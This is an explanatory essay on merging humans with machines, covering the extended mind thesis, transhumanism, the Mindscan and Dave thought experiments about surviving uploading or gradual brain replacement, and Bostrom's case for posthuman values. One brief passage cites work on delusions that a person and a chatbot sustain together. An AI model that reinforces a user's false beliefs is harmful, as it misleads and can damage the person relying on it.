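# Merging humans with machines, and whether human values would survive it

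## What merging with machines means and what it could preserve

Merging with machines, in the broad sense, means joining human thought to computers so closely, and for so long, that the two work as one system. Some people use the term for brain implants, while others mean moving a whole mind into a computer or habitually asking a chatbot about everything. The broad sense includes all of these, along with brain replacement and linked minds. Some technologists hope for merger, partly because they doubt that unaided humans can keep up with AI. Critics fear that the resulting beings would not be the people who began the process, or would not care about the same things.

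### Four forms of merger

The mildest form of merging requires no change to the body. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) imagine a man, Theodore, who carries an AI moral adviser on his phone everywhere he goes and always accepts its advice without hesitation. Software now does much of his moral reasoning, although he has no brain implant. Erler and Müller doubt that every such aid improves the person who uses it. A calculator gives the right product without making anyone better at arithmetic, so many writers class it as a tool and reserve "enhancement" for technology that alters a person's own functioning. A wider term, uplift, covers any use of technology to raise human abilities, whether or not it puts a machine inside the body. It would include a drug that sharpened memory, even though taking the drug would not merge anyone with a machine.

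A brain-computer interface goes further by reading signals from the brain, sending signals into it, or both. A person with paralysis can use one to control a tablet by thought. Some interfaces need surgery to place electrodes in the head, while others pick up brain activity from outside it, which is less risky but gives a coarser signal. Erler and Müller point out that the paralysed user regains an ordinary ability, using a computer, through an ability that healthy people lack. The treatment is therefore also an enhancement.

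Gradual replacement and uploading would change what the mind runs on. In gradual replacement, surgeons would replace small parts of a brain with artificial parts that do the same work, until no original tissue remained. Uploading means copying or moving the working organisation of a brain into a computer. Nobody has done either to a human brain. In an opinion article in *The Nation*, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

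The remaining form of merging links human minds to one another. Erler and Müller cite reports that the American and Chinese militaries have considered interfaces that would pass thoughts directly from one brain to another, so that soldiers could communicate in silence. Such a link might do little more than a very good radio does. The most extreme version is a hivemind, a group of linked agents that forms a further agent with moral importance of its own.

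The forms of merging lie on a continuum. *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes devices that range from plainly external tools to systems that users experience as part of themselves. The forms also differ in how easily a person can back out. Theodore can leave his phone at home, a patient with an implant may need another operation, and someone whose brain tissue is gone cannot go back.

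### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Whether Theodore has merged with his phone or just owns it depends on whether a mind has to stay inside the head. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that it does not. Their extended mind thesis holds that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking when they play the right role in it.

Clark and Chalmers begin with three ways of judging whether a shape on a screen will fit a socket. A person can rotate the shape in imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future, use a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. They think the implant is plainly on a par with imagination. But the button does the same computational work as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull. Treating that difference as decisive would assume, without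 argument, that the mind ends at the skull.

The button case occurs in the video game Tetris, where players need about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a piece 90 degrees mentally, but only about 300 to select the button and let the machine rotate it. Players use the button to find out whether pieces fit as well as to position them. Clark and Chalmers conclude from such cases that if part of the world does something that everyone would accept as thinking had it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. Philosophers later named this claim the parity principle.

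Their best-known example extends the claim from processing to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides him just as a stored memory guides Inga. They then imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inward, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street, so he walks there instead. Since nothing inside the two men differs, the difference in belief must lie in the notebooks.

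The notebook qualifies because of how Otto uses it. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get at its contents, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why the entry is there. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last feature is necessary, since people might pick up beliefs without noticing.

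Clark and Chalmers answer several common objections. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and drink or sleep can temporarily cut off her access to her memory. Otto's access is slow, but a woman with a poor connection to her own biological memory would still have beliefs. Otto has to read his entries, but Clark and Chalmers see no reason why how remembering feels should decide what counts as a belief. They make one large concession, which is that conscious experience may well occur only in the head.

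A rival view, embedded cognition, accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings but denies that the surroundings ever become part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* treats that denial as the only point of disagreement. The parity principle alone cannot settle it, because an opponent can agree that the notebook does the job of a memory and conclude that this is not enough to make it mental. Choosing between the two readings seems to require a prior view on whether minds can extend at all.

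Chatbots fit the Otto case badly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that because language models make confident mistakes, a sensible user checks their output, whereas Otto does not check his notebook. A well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this gives Theodore, who accepts all advice without hesitation, a better claim to have merged with his adviser than a careful user has. Even he falls short of Otto in one respect, because his adviser composes advice he has never considered, while Otto's notebook returns what Otto put there. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for such cases, "midtended" cognition, which lies between what a person intends from within and what a tool extends.

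In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that looks up passages from Clark's publications, and asked whether the chatbot itself, rather than its user, is an extended system. They concluded that it is not, which leaves open whether its human users are.

The thesis matters morally because Clark and Chalmers apply it to the self. If Otto's notebook is part of Otto, then tearing out its pages may be closer to injuring him than to damaging his property. By the same reasoning, a company that quietly changed Theodore's adviser would be changing Theodore. Errors can spread this way as well as knowledge. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies the Otto case to delusions that a person and a chatbot sustain together. Someone who rejects the thesis would call all this outside influence. On either view, years of reliance could alter a person's skills and values, which is a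 good reason to count constant use of AI as a form of merger even while philosophers disagree about the thesis.

### Transhumanism, posthumanism and two outlooks

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human limits. To transhumanists, a posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made out of one, whose abilities far exceed any present human's. Radical enhancements are the changes that would produce such a being, while moderate enhancements keep a person within or near the present human range. Hearing slightly sharper than a healthy young adult's would be a moderate enhancement, and being able to follow a thousand conversations at once would be a radical one. Villa and El Ali draw a similar line between their own field, which mostly seeks incremental improvements with available tools, and transhumanism, which aims to go beyond biological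 limits.

There are two broad outlooks on whether radical change to humans would be good. On the human-centred outlook, any such change should be judged by present human lives, bonds and values. Someone who holds this view can welcome an implant that restores speech and still object to one that would leave a mother indifferent to her children, however clever it made her. On the enhancement-centred outlook, greater abilities and better kinds of experience are worth pursuing even if the resulting beings are no longer human. Its supporters can reply that evolution did not set human limits for anyone's benefit, and that a being with deeper understanding and less suffering might lead a better life than any human has.

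Not all transhumanists are on the enhancement-centred side. A person might want to live for five hundred years to spend them with the same friends, which is a human-centred reason for a radical change. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, goes further and calls transhumanism as a whole human-centric, because it keeps the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress and seeks to elevate the human condition.

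Ferrando writes from a separate tradition with a confusingly similar name. Posthumanism, in this academic sense, questions the idea that humans have a fixed nature that sets them apart from and above animals and machines. One of its main sources is the work of Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist who trained as a biologist. Her essay *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016; first published in 1985) defines the cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and declares that people are already cyborgs. It describes a breakdown of the boundaries between human and animal, between organism and machine, and between the physical and the nonphysical. Haraway wrote it to urge feminists and socialists to contest technology from within, and she named militarism as one of the cyborg's origins.

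Haraway is an awkward figurehead for posthumanism. In the interview *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (Gane and Haraway, 2006), she said of the word "posthuman": "I've stopped using it." She thought enthusiasts could too easily turn it into a call for the next evolutionary stage. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) keeps the word but makes the same distinction, treating posthumanism as a critique of humanism rather than a forecast of what will replace humans.

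This critique complicates both outlooks. If "human" has never had a settled boundary, it is harder to say what a merger would have to preserve. Ferrando adds that Western societies long denied full human status to many people, including women and those they enslaved. Given that history, a society with both enhanced and ordinary people could not assume that everyone would be granted that status.

### From Huxley's essay to brain-interface companies

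The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. He hoped that humanity as a whole would transcend its limits through science and reason, and expected it to remain human. Machines played little part in this vision, but became more prominent in 1960, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in an article on adapting the human body to space. That year, the Japanese architecture critic Noboru Kawazoe imagined everyone wearing a "brain wave receiver" that would share each person's thoughts with everyone else, until only a collective will remained.

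The most familiar villains based on that prospect are the Borg, cyborgs who absorb other peoples into a single collective by force. They first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989.

An organised transhumanist movement was forming at about the same time. The philosopher Max More set out its principles in 1990, and Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that human and machine intelligence would merge, with the decisive point coming around 2045. Companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs now work on interfaces that such a merger might need, although the first users of implants have been patients.

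### Three meanings of "preserving human values"

People who ask whether human values would survive a merger may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether the person survives. Suppose a woman has her brain replaced or copied, and afterwards someone with her memories answers to her name. This person may be the same woman, or she may have died and a successor taken her place. Scans and interviews could show that this person remembers and behaves as she did, but they could not by themselves show that this is enough for her to have survived, because that also depends on what a person is.

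Whether the resulting being still holds human values, such as attachment to particular people, a sense of fairness and a horror of cruelty, is a separate question from whether it is the same person. A being could hold all of these values without being the same person as anyone who lived before, as children do when they grow up. Someone may also clearly survive but slowly stop caring about what once mattered most to them. This is value drift, a change in what a person or society values through steps that need not have been chosen for that purpose. Values often drift in ordinary lives too, so drift alone would not make a merger bad. Much depends on which values are lost and on who or what directs the change.

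The remaining question is whether the unenhanced, meaning people who do not or cannot take up the technology, would keep their standing and their say. They keep their standing if others still give their interests full weight. To have a say, they need some real power over common decisions, including the power to refuse the technology without losing their livelihood. Erler and Müller warn that people who cannot afford AI aids, or cannot get them through a school or employer, could fall behind in work and health. That could happen even if uploads had admirable values.

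Altman's plan shows how the answers can differ. If an upload made at his death worked perfectly, and the resulting mind loved the same people and kept the same principles, human values would have survived in that mind. It would still be unclear whether Altman had survived, since his brain would have stopped working and a computer would have started. Torres predicts that the very rich would keep the masses out of any digital afterlife. Torres bases this prediction mainly on how technology billionaires live now, with their gated communities and bunkers, and future prices or laws could prove it wrong. But if Torres is right, most of humanity could suffer a severe loss of standing even if uploading worked perfectly.

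Torres reports that Altman has also suggested merger might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. This could reverse the pattern, because the user would certainly still be alive and the neighbours would keep their votes, but the user's values might shift a little with every conversation.

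## Thought experiments about whether a person would survive merging

Whether someone survives a merger is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual over time. Likeness does not settle the question, because identical twins can be very alike and still be two people, while a girl is the same person as the old woman she becomes, even though they may have little in common. Philosophers have therefore mostly argued from imagined cases, many of which they devised long before anyone was trying to build the technology for merging.

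Whether a person would survive merging with a machine depends on which of their properties are essential, meaning that the person would cease to exist without them. In *Future Minds*, Schneider (2008) uses the example of an espresso machine, which is still the same machine after it is turned off, but not after it melts. If someone lost an essential property in becoming more intelligent, they would cease to exist, and the more intelligent being would be someone else.

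### The main theories of the person

On the psychological continuity theory, which goes back to John Locke, people persist because their memories, beliefs and character carry over from one time to the next. In 1785 Thomas Reid found a flaw in the simplest version, which relies on memory alone. He imagined a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged at school, which the officer still remembered. On this version, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is impossible. Philosophers usually fix this by letting a chain of overlapping memories connect the general to the boy. On the revised theory, people could survive gradual replacement and uploading, at least if the result were conscious, and could survive an implant if it left enough of their psychology in place.

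Patternism is a computational version of this theory, and many transhumanists hold it. The pattern is the way a brain processes information, including its senses, memory, attention and reasoning, and it can continue in any suitable material. Kurzweil supports the idea by noting that brains constantly replace their molecules, and he compares a person to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks. On this view, a modest implant could be more dangerous than an exact silicon copy of the whole brain, because an enhancement is meant to change how the brain works. Schneider thinks that erasing someone's childhood memories would clearly break the pattern and that routine cell repair would not. She finds no clear answer for a memory chip or a new sense such as echolocation.

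Brain-based materialists identify a person with the physical material of the brain and body. On their view, a person could survive the addition of a chip that works alongside an intact brain, but replacing the brain bit by bit would eventually end the person's existence, and a destructive upload would end it at once.

On the no-self view, which has roots in Buddhism and in David Hume, there are thoughts and impressions but no underlying self that has them. If so, no procedure can end a self, and people can decide about enhancement on other grounds, such as how much future beings would suffer. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) also covers theories on which a person is a soul or something else nonphysical. Someone who believes this has to ask whether the soul would stay with the altered brain.

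None of these theories has majority support. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent towards a biological one. The survey also asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter. Of the respondents, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies.

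### The man who wakes up in his old body

Schneider set out her best-known argument against uploading in *Artificial You* (2019), and Nautilus published an excerpt. She begins with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. A company offers to scan his brain and load its configuration into a durable android, which will take over his possessions and legal identity. The original Jake will spend his remaining time in a moon colony. He lies down in the scanner looking forward to life as the android. Then the doctor tells him to come out, and he finds he still has his old body and tumour.

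According to patternism, anyone with Jake's configuration is Jake. The android and the man in the scanner both have it, and each feels continuous with the man who lay down. If both were Jake, they would be the same person, yet only one is dying. Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. She concludes that having Jake's configuration is not enough to make someone Jake.

A patternist might reply that the problem comes from leaving the original alive. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so the android would be Jake if the scan had killed the man in the scanner. Schneider had tried to rebut this reply in 2008 with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine scans an astronaut's brain and builds a duplicate of her on a distant planet. If she is still on Earth afterwards, the duplicate is plainly not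 her. Schneider argues that killing her could not turn the duplicate into her, because whether somebody else lives or dies is not an essential property of a person.

A patternist could instead say that having the same pattern is necessary for survival but not sufficient, and add a second condition. Schneider considers requiring a continuous path through space and time. A woman who goes out to collect her post passes through every point between her door and the letterbox, and her whole life traces one unbroken line. Jake's line is also unbroken when he walks into the laboratory, walks out and flies to the moon. For the android to be Jake, the line would have to jump from the scanner to the android's body. Under this condition, the man on the moon is Jake, and the android is a new person who wrongly believes he is Jake.

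This condition solves the reduplication problem, but it also means that a person can't survive by being uploaded. An upload begins somewhere other than the brain, so it fails the condition and would be a different person, even if the scan destroys the original and there is only one copy.

Chalmers disputes the added condition in a reply to Joseph Corabi and Schneider, who developed the argument together. He points out that some objects can move without passing through the space in between. A university can move to another town by decree, and a database can move from one computer to another. These examples refute the claim that no object can do this, but they support uploading less than they seem to, because whether a relocated university is the same university seems partly a matter of convention. Chalmers himself says in *Mind Uploading* that the question of personal survival seems deeper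 than the question of whether a ship rebuilt plank by plank is the same ship.

Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* questions whose testimony should count after a man named Jake is uploaded. The upload wakes up convinced that the procedure worked, but people dismiss this because the person left behind is equally convinced that it failed. The paper's complaint about this dismissal is fair, but it doesn't establish the patternist's view that the upload is Jake. It shows only that the two have equal claims to be Jake, and they cannot both be him.

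Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like the text of a novel. One person could then have many instances, just as a novel can have many copies. Turner and Schneider reject any such view because an abstract program has no location and causes nothing, whereas people's thoughts make them act. A patternist could answer that a person is a running program, which does have a location and effects. But two runs of the same program are separate processes, so the reduplication problem returns.

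### Egan's jewel

In Egan's (1995) short story *Learning to Be Me*, nearly everyone grows up with a small computer in their head, called the jewel, that learns to copy their brain. It receives the same signals from the senses as the brain does, and a device called the teacher corrects it whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons give the jewel control of the body, turn off the teacher and compare jewel and brain for a week. Then they remove the brain and fill the space with tissue that cannot think.

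The narrator is afraid to switch, and he flees the hospital on the day he and his wife, Daphne, are due to have the operation. She goes ahead and writes to him afterwards: "I'm exactly the person I've always been." Letters like this cannot reassure him, because a jewel spends decades learning to imitate its owner.

He eventually books another operation. Two months before it, his body stops obeying him and carries on with an ordinary Sunday while he panics inside. He works out that the teacher has broken down and that he is the jewel. He has never controlled the body, and only the teacher's corrections made it seem that he did. He plans to hide the fault, but when the switch gives him control he panics, and is sure that the monitoring computer has exposed him. The surgeons still destroy the brain, killing the conscious man whose life he takes over. He concludes that the hospital erased its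 record of the mismatch and got rid of the only witness.

It is obvious in *Mindscan* that there are two Jakes, but in this story neither copy knows about the other until their thoughts begin to differ. The story also separates the fear that a machine copy could not feel from the fear that the original would die. As a teenager the narrator doubted that a jewel could feel love as he did, and he was wrong, because he was a jewel himself. But the operation still kills somebody, which is a reason to fear any procedure that builds a second mind beside the brain and then discards the brain. It is a weaker reason to fear replacing a brain part by part, because the skull need never contain two complete minds.

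### Whether a silicon brain would be conscious

Even if a person's memories and character carried over perfectly, microchips might be the wrong material for conscious experience, which Schneider treats as a separate danger. If so, she told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, replacing parts of the brain with them would diminish or end a person's life as a conscious being. The result could be what philosophers call a zombie, which talks and acts as the person did but feels nothing. Chalmers similarly says that if an upload cannot be conscious, then arguably nobody has survived.

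But he expects that a good enough copy would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), he defends the principle that two systems with the same detailed pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He supposes that this is false and that a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, feels nothing. Surgeons could create a series of brains between his and Robot's by replacing one neuron with a chip that gives the same output for every input, then two neurons, and so on. Experience would have to disappear somewhere in the series.

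Experience might vanish at a single step. Swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would then turn a whole field of experience off and on, which would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any known to scientists. Otherwise experience would fade gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Where an ordinary spectator would see bright red and yellow uniforms and have a throbbing headache, Joe sees tepid pink and feels only a slight twinge. But because his brain functions just as before, he praises the vivid colours and complains about his head. He is rational and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it is much more plausible that nothing fades, in which case Robot is conscious.

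*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a cruder argument as a challenge to its own view. The argument treats the loss of one neuron as negligible and repeats the step until none remain. This is weak because many negligible changes can add up to a large one. Chalmers's version is stronger because he asks what people partway through the process would experience.

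Chalmers presents the argument as a case about plausibility, not as proof, and it has critics. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that it will not persuade its intended audience, because people who doubt that silicon can be conscious have little reason to trust what a half-silicon person says about his experiences. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that consciousness may have blurred boundaries and depend on brain activity as a whole. Someone partway through the replacement could then be a borderline case of a conscious being, without having faded experiences. Mogensen also notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. In that case, uploading would still fail.

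Schneider hopes to get evidence from real patients with a "chip test", in which surgeons replace tissue that supports consciousness with a chip and see whether the patient reports losing part of their conscious experience. If the patient reported that part of the visual field had gone dark, that would be good evidence that the chip doesn't support consciousness as the tissue did. If the patient reported no loss, that would show much less. A chip that did exactly what the neurons did would produce the same words whether or not anything had faded, so Joe would pass the test too.

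### A brain replaced one per cent at a time

In an example from *Mind Uploading*, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work, finishing after 100 months. Even if his consciousness carries over, the theories differ on whether he survives.

| Theory | After 1 month | After 50 months | After 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity or simple patternism | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives |
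| Patternism with a continuous path | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave survives, if the circuits are in his skull |
| Brain-based materialism | Dave survives | No clear answer | Dave is dead |
| Soul theory | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul stays |
| No-self view | No self to lose | No self to lose | No self to lose |

Chalmers thinks Dave survives. It is hard to believe that one month's operation could turn Dave into somebody else, and if no single operation does, the man at the end is still Dave. Anyone who claims that a particular month's operation kills Dave faces the same question about smaller steps, down to a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying.

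Schneider had used nearly the same case in 2008 to attack patternism. The person clearly survives the replacement of the first 1 per cent of the brain, but she infers that the person does not survive the whole process, because the brain then consists entirely of new matter, like the astronaut's duplicate. Since no percentage could plausibly mark the change, she concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism. This seems unfair, because a patternist thinks the person survives every step and so doesn't have to name a percentage. Anyone who thinks Dave is alive at the start and dead at the end faces the difficulty, including brain-based materialists.

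They can reply that dying, like going bald, doesn't have to happen at a precise moment. Chalmers asks why, in that case, the natural replacement of matter in the brain isn't slowly killing everyone. But a living brain builds new molecules into its existing tissue, whereas Dave's surgeons remove the tissue, and a materialist can reasonably think this difference matters.

Chalmers also relies on continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout, he seems to have a single, unbroken stream of consciousness, which Chalmers takes as very strong evidence that the same person has survived. He then imagines the replacement taking hours, minutes and finally seconds. Each increase in speed seems too small to matter, yet at the limit the whole brain is replaced at once, which is much like a destructive upload. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading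 Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods are equivalent, so nobody should trust only the gradual one. Someone who is sure that scanning kills could accept the equivalence and conclude that gradual replacement kills too. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

Even gradual replacement can produce a second candidate for being Dave. Suppose the surgeons keep every piece of tissue they remove and later reassemble the pieces into a living brain in a new body. Thomas Hobbes raised the same puzzle about a ship rebuilt from its old planks. One man would have Dave's unbroken stream of consciousness, and the other would have his original brain matter. Both would remember Dave's childhood, so simple patternism would again face the reduplication problem.

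### Parfit on what matters in survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each hemisphere of a man's brain into a different body, producing two people with his memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say that the man had survived. When both succeed, he cannot be identical to both, because they are two different people. But his connection to each is as good as it would have been if the other transplant had failed, so it is hard to see how the second success could amount to death. Parfit concluded that people should care about this psychological connection, which he called relation R, and that it can hold between one person and two later ones. Defenders of hiveminds have since used this idea.

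On this view, patternists no longer have to decide which man in the *Mindscan* case is Jake. He has two successors and stands in relation R to both. Chalmers considers this the best reply for an optimist about uploading, though it leaves awkward practical questions, such as who should own Jake's house. It also implies that the man on the moon should find his approaching death much less terrible, since someone very like him will live on. Parfit accepted roughly this conclusion, but few people in Jake's place would find it very comforting.

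On Parfit's view, we also don't need to decide whether the person survives in partial cases. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a version of his teleporter that has re-created only some of a person's cells. Someone who sees the self as a bundle of connected mental states can say how similar and connected the two people are, and deny that there is any further fact about whether they are the same person.

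The drawback is that survival may seem less worth wanting. According to *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, people who reduce identity to a pattern have to explain why they should want to survive as posthumans, while those who think identity is something more have to explain how they could survive that change. Chalmers suspects that if there is no deep fact about survival, nobody has a special reason to care about their own future self, though he finds it impossible to give up this kind of concern.

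### Adding to the brain without replacing it

Turner and Schneider do not expect philosophers to settle the dispute before people have to make choices, and recommend "metaphysical humility". They mainly advise adding to the brain without removing any of it. AI components could support intact tissue, and biological therapies could keep that tissue alive for longer. The person should survive this if brain-based materialism is true, or if a psychological theory is true and their memories and character change slowly enough. Turner and Schneider admit that a radical enough addition might still end the person. They want regulators to make sellers explain the identity dispute to customers, much as genetic counsellors explain the implications of a test.

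Devices outside the body might even help people remain themselves. On the psychological continuity theory, Otto's notebook could help keep him in existence by preserving connections that Alzheimer's disease would otherwise destroy. Narrative theories are less encouraging. They hold that people remain themselves partly by making sense of their lives as a continuing story, and a wearable camera that automatically edited each day's pictures into a life story might take over some of that work.

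How much caution makes sense also depends on what a person stands to lose. Schneider told Horgan that she would prefer slow, biological enhancements, but might take a chance on brain chips if a brain tumour left her a month to live.

### What imagined cases can establish

An imagined case can refute a theory by exposing a contradiction. Simple patternism implies that Jake and the android are one person and also that they are two, which is a decisive problem even if nobody ever builds a scanner. Reid's general exposes a similar contradiction in the simplest memory theory. Imagined cases are much less useful for choosing among the remaining theories, because each has a consequence that many people find hard to believe. Intuitions also depend on how the story is told. Dave seems to survive his hundred small operations, while Jake's scan seems to fail, although Wiley and Koene may be right that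 the two procedures do not differ in any important way.

Most of the thought experiments also assume perfect technology. Chalmers grants that if neurons do something no computer can reproduce, nobody could build a computer that functions exactly as a brain does. Trials of real implants can show whether users feel different, but that doesn't settle whether they are the same person, because someone can feel like a different person without being one, and a perfect duplicate would believe it was the original.

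An upload's satisfaction would not prove that the original person had survived. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, pointed out that a faithful copy of an uploading enthusiast would be enthusiastic by definition. Even so, Chalmers expects that most people would come to accept gradual uploading as survival once friends and relatives had been through it and seemed unchanged.

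Bamford and Danaher think such acceptance is part of what survival would require, and compare it to how Tibetan Buddhists recognise each new Dalai Lama as the same person as the last. If they are right, a society could partly decide whether its members survive uploading. Schneider objects that some conventions do not deserve acceptance. If uploading kills people, a society that agreed to call it survival would have no obvious way to discover its mistake.

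## Arguments over whether human values should judge the change

Suppose a woman survives merging with a machine and gains an intellect far beyond any human's. Before the operation she loved novels and long dinners with her sister. Afterwards both bore her, but she is glad she merged. She has lost a great deal if judged by her old values, but very little if judged by her new ones. People with a human-centred outlook and those with an enhancement-centred one disagree about how much weight the old values deserve. That is a separate question from how likely the values are to change.

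### Posthuman goods by present standards

Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, rejects Nick Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman but calls it the most developed. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as someone with at least one capacity far beyond the human range, in health, thinking or emotional life. An otherwise ordinary person who stayed fit for 500 years would qualify. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive today could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

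*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the philosopher David Lewis's dispositional theory of value to answer the objection that people today have no reason to want goods they cannot imagine. On this theory, your values are the things you would want to want if you knew them fully and thought about them as clearly as possible. A man who has been deaf from birth may have no wish to hear a string quartet, but hearing one is already a value for him if he would want to want it once he knew what it was like. Posthuman goods could be values for people today in the same way, so someone could pursue them without giving up human values for alien ones.

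This shows only that posthuman goods might be good by present standards, because a fully informed person might also recoil from them. To argue that the hopeful answer is more likely, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The sage says that so vast a territory surely contains something of enormous value. The range of possible posthuman lives is similarly far larger than the range of human ones. But a larger territory also has more deserts and swamps, and someone whose brain tissue is gone can't go back, as the tribe could, if they dislike what they find.

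Bostrom also describes a posthuman's 170th birthday. She listens to music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak, plays a game more enjoyable than anything from her first hundred years, and helps people who have had bad luck. Her life sounds wonderful mainly because it includes friendship, kindness and delight in art, which people already value, so a reader who judges by human values could welcome nearly all of it. The description is much less useful for thinking about goods that no human could recognise.

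Those goods also raise a difficulty for Lewis's test. A person may need a posthuman's mind to be perfectly acquainted with a posthuman's pleasures, and a judge with such a mind is no longer much like the person whose values are in question. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar, who supports modest enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, denies that such a judge has any authority. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he says that people may reject the judge's verdict on their love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen.

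Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults lose interest in their toys, but nobody thinks it would have been better for them to remain infants. If people normally matured into posthumans, he argues, everyone would consider it a misfortune not to. Agar replies that children are answerable to their future adult selves for their choices because most children want to grow up and will. An adult who does not expect radical enhancement has no such future self to answer to. Agar's reply is a good defence of people who decline enhancement, but it does little to dissuade anyone who longs to become posthuman. He accepts that people who expect radical enhancement should judge their present choices partly by what their enhanced selves would know.

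Another objection is that what is good for a creature depends on its kind, so it would do a clover no good to become a rhododendron. Bostrom replies that a plant has interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas people's interests depend partly on what they care about. He accepts, though, that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment was to a wife who wanted him to stay human. In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake reports Martha Nussbaum's stronger claim that humans cannot meaningfully choose a non-human life because nothing in their present lives gives them a basis for the choice. Blake answers, following Richard Volkman, that trying to exceed human limits is part of human nature. That seems true of some people, and it gives them a human reason to choose such a life, but others are content as they are.

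### The reversal test applied to intelligence

Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect in *The Reversal Test* that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

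Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by considering the opposite change. Suppose a safe, affordable treatment would make everyone more intelligent. Some critics expect the results to be bad on balance, because people might get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and hardly anyone thinks it would. But critics who reject both changes seem to believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few possible levels can be optimal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current one were. Bostrom and Ord conclude that these critics should explain why it is, and that if they can't, they are probably biased.

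They consider several explanations on the critics' behalf:

- **Evolution may have found the best level.** This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favoured reproduction, not happiness, and it worked under conditions in which food for a larger brain was scarce.
- **Changing may cost too much.** Schools would need new curricula, and some games would become too easy. These costs would arise once, while the benefits would last.
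- **The results may be bad in ways nobody foresees.** They may also be unexpectedly good. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or humour.
- **Only effects on people who already exist may matter.** But eating lead paint would be bad for those people because it would lower their intelligence, so a modest rise should be good for them.

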